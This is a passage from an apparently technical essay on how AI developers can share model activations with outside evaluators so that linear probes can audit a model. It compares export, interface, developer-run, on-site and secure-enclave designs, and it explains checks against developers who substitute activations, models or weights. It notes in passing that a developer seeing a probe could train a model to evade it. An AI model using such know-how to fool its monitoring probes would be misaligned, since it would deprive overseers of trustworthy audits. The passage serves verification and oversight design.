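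- Average activations for each transcript take up 164 MB and are enough to train new linear probes on averages.
- A random 1% of the token activations takes up 1.6 GB and lets the evaluator look for unexpected groups.
- Scores from 100 different probes take up 2 GB and can include probes for topic, test-like wording and random directions.

The developer could also export full activations for public transcripts and only probe scores for confidential ones. The evaluator would develop the probe on the public transcripts. If the probe's scores on the confidential ones looked odd, the evaluator could ask for a few more measurements.

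Returning scores protects the activations only if the developer limits how many probes the evaluator can run on each text. Someone with scores from 8,192 independent linear probes could calculate the original vector, apart from rounding errors. Those scores would also take up 164 GB.

A limit on total downloads helps to protect the weights. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes such limits for closed models on future services modelled on NDIF, the research service for large open-weight models, so that stealing the weights would take all users' combined bandwidth for months or years. With a hypothetical limit of 1 GB per day, copying a trillion-parameter model would take about five and a half years at 16 bits and about a year and a half at 4 bits. Downloading the 164 GB of activations would take 164 days, and downloading the scores would take about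 half an hour. Such a limit doesn't protect small secrets like a system prompt, which may take up only a few kilobytes.

### Five ways to share activations

The table compares five designs. None of them removes the need for trust.

| Design | What leaves the developer | What the evaluator can verify | What the evaluator must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported activations | Vectors for agreed texts and layers | The probe's training, baselines and error rates | The model, input, layer and precision |
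| Interface returning selected layers | Vectors on request | The same, plus consistency on new texts | The model behind the interface |
| Probe code that the developer runs | Scores | The submitted code and calculations on the scores | The whole run, including whether the code ran unchanged |
| On-site work on company devices | Approved results | The code, the logs and new runs | That the company's labels and systems are what they appear to be |
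| Secure enclave | The approved program's output | Which program and weights ran | The hardware, and that customers receive the same model |

Exported files are the simplest to work with and the easiest to reanalyse later, but the developer can't be sure of getting every copy back. An interface lets the developer restrict which layers the evaluator can read, count the queries and cut off access. It also lets the evaluator run follow-up tests.

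If the developer runs the evaluator's code internally, it exposes less of the model, but it sees the probe and the test texts and could later train a model to evade that probe. The evaluator can hold some tests back, but the developer will see them once they are run. The developer also has to inspect the code, because a program with access to the model could hide other data in its output.

With linear probes, the evaluator in this design can check for mistakes in the scoring code by submitting three probes with weights w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂, all with zero bias, and asking for the scores before the sigmoid. For each input, the third probe's score should equal the sum of the other two, apart from rounding. Activations from the wrong model would also pass this check.

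Working on site, as in OpenAI's pilot in summer 2026, gives the evaluator more freedom without large data exports. Using company devices that stay in the building makes accidental leaks less likely. But the evaluator may not be able to take away enough data for anyone else to check the analysis.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a program while preventing the machine's owner from reading or changing the data inside. In a process called attestation, the hardware can sign a statement containing hashes (short fingerprints) of the program and the weights file. The evaluator could then check that the agreed program ran, while the developer keeps the weights secret. The evaluator might also be able to keep the test texts secret from the developer.

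Doing this with a frontier model is much harder, because the protection must cover every GPU and every connection that handles the data. Charnock and colleagues consider enclaves promising but expect that they will have to become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale. They also note that all parties must still be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data it used, also need to become more efficient.

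For a first study on public transcripts, exporting averaged activations from one middle layer is a reasonable compromise. The researcher can train new probes and test them properly, and the data contains no private text if the developer leaves out its own hidden text. For customer conversations, it is better for the developer to run the probe internally or have the evaluator work on site.

### Checking the model and the input

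The duplicate transcripts and log-probability comparison suggested earlier wouldn't catch a developer that deliberately sent activations from a different model or text. Stronger checks need access to the weights, more detailed outputs or special hardware.

Only someone with the weights can check whether a given text produced a set of activations, but the check can be very precise. When Słowikowski and Majewski fed the correct text back through GPT-2, the activations matched almost perfectly. By the end of the text, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for a wrong reconstruction than for the correct text. Different hardware or batch sizes would make the match less exact, so the inspector should first measure how much the activations vary between runs of the same text.

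Finlayson and colleagues found that a single complete set of output probabilities can reveal which model produced it, because each model's outputs can vary only in certain directions. Their method can also detect some kinds of updates to a model. An evaluator could use it to compare the replay with the public model, but only if both return enough information about their outputs. The developer may refuse because the same information reveals the model's width. A perfect match would confirm only the outputs, since the developer could still attach the wrong middle-layer activations.

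Activations can also reveal a model's family. Dong and colleagues trained detectors on activations from three open-weight models and could almost perfectly identify which family a model came from. Such detectors could expose a developer who passed off a modified Llama as a new model. But they require reference activations from each candidate, and they don't distinguish between checkpoints of the same closed model.

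Attestation links the result to a specific weights file, but the evaluator also needs evidence that customers are served the same weights. Otherwise, the enclave could correctly process a safer version of the model that the public never uses. To provide this evidence, the developer could publish a hash of the weights when it releases the model and have its public servers attest to the same hash.

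An inspector with access to the weights can instead recompute the activations for a random sample of transcripts, which takes less computation. The developer first commits to the weights and the complete set of activations by publishing their hashes, so it can't change either after learning which transcripts the inspector will check. If 5% of the transcripts have false activations, checking 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The evaluator doesn't need to see the weights but has to trust the inspector. The inspector still needs to confirm that the hashed weights are those of the model customers use.
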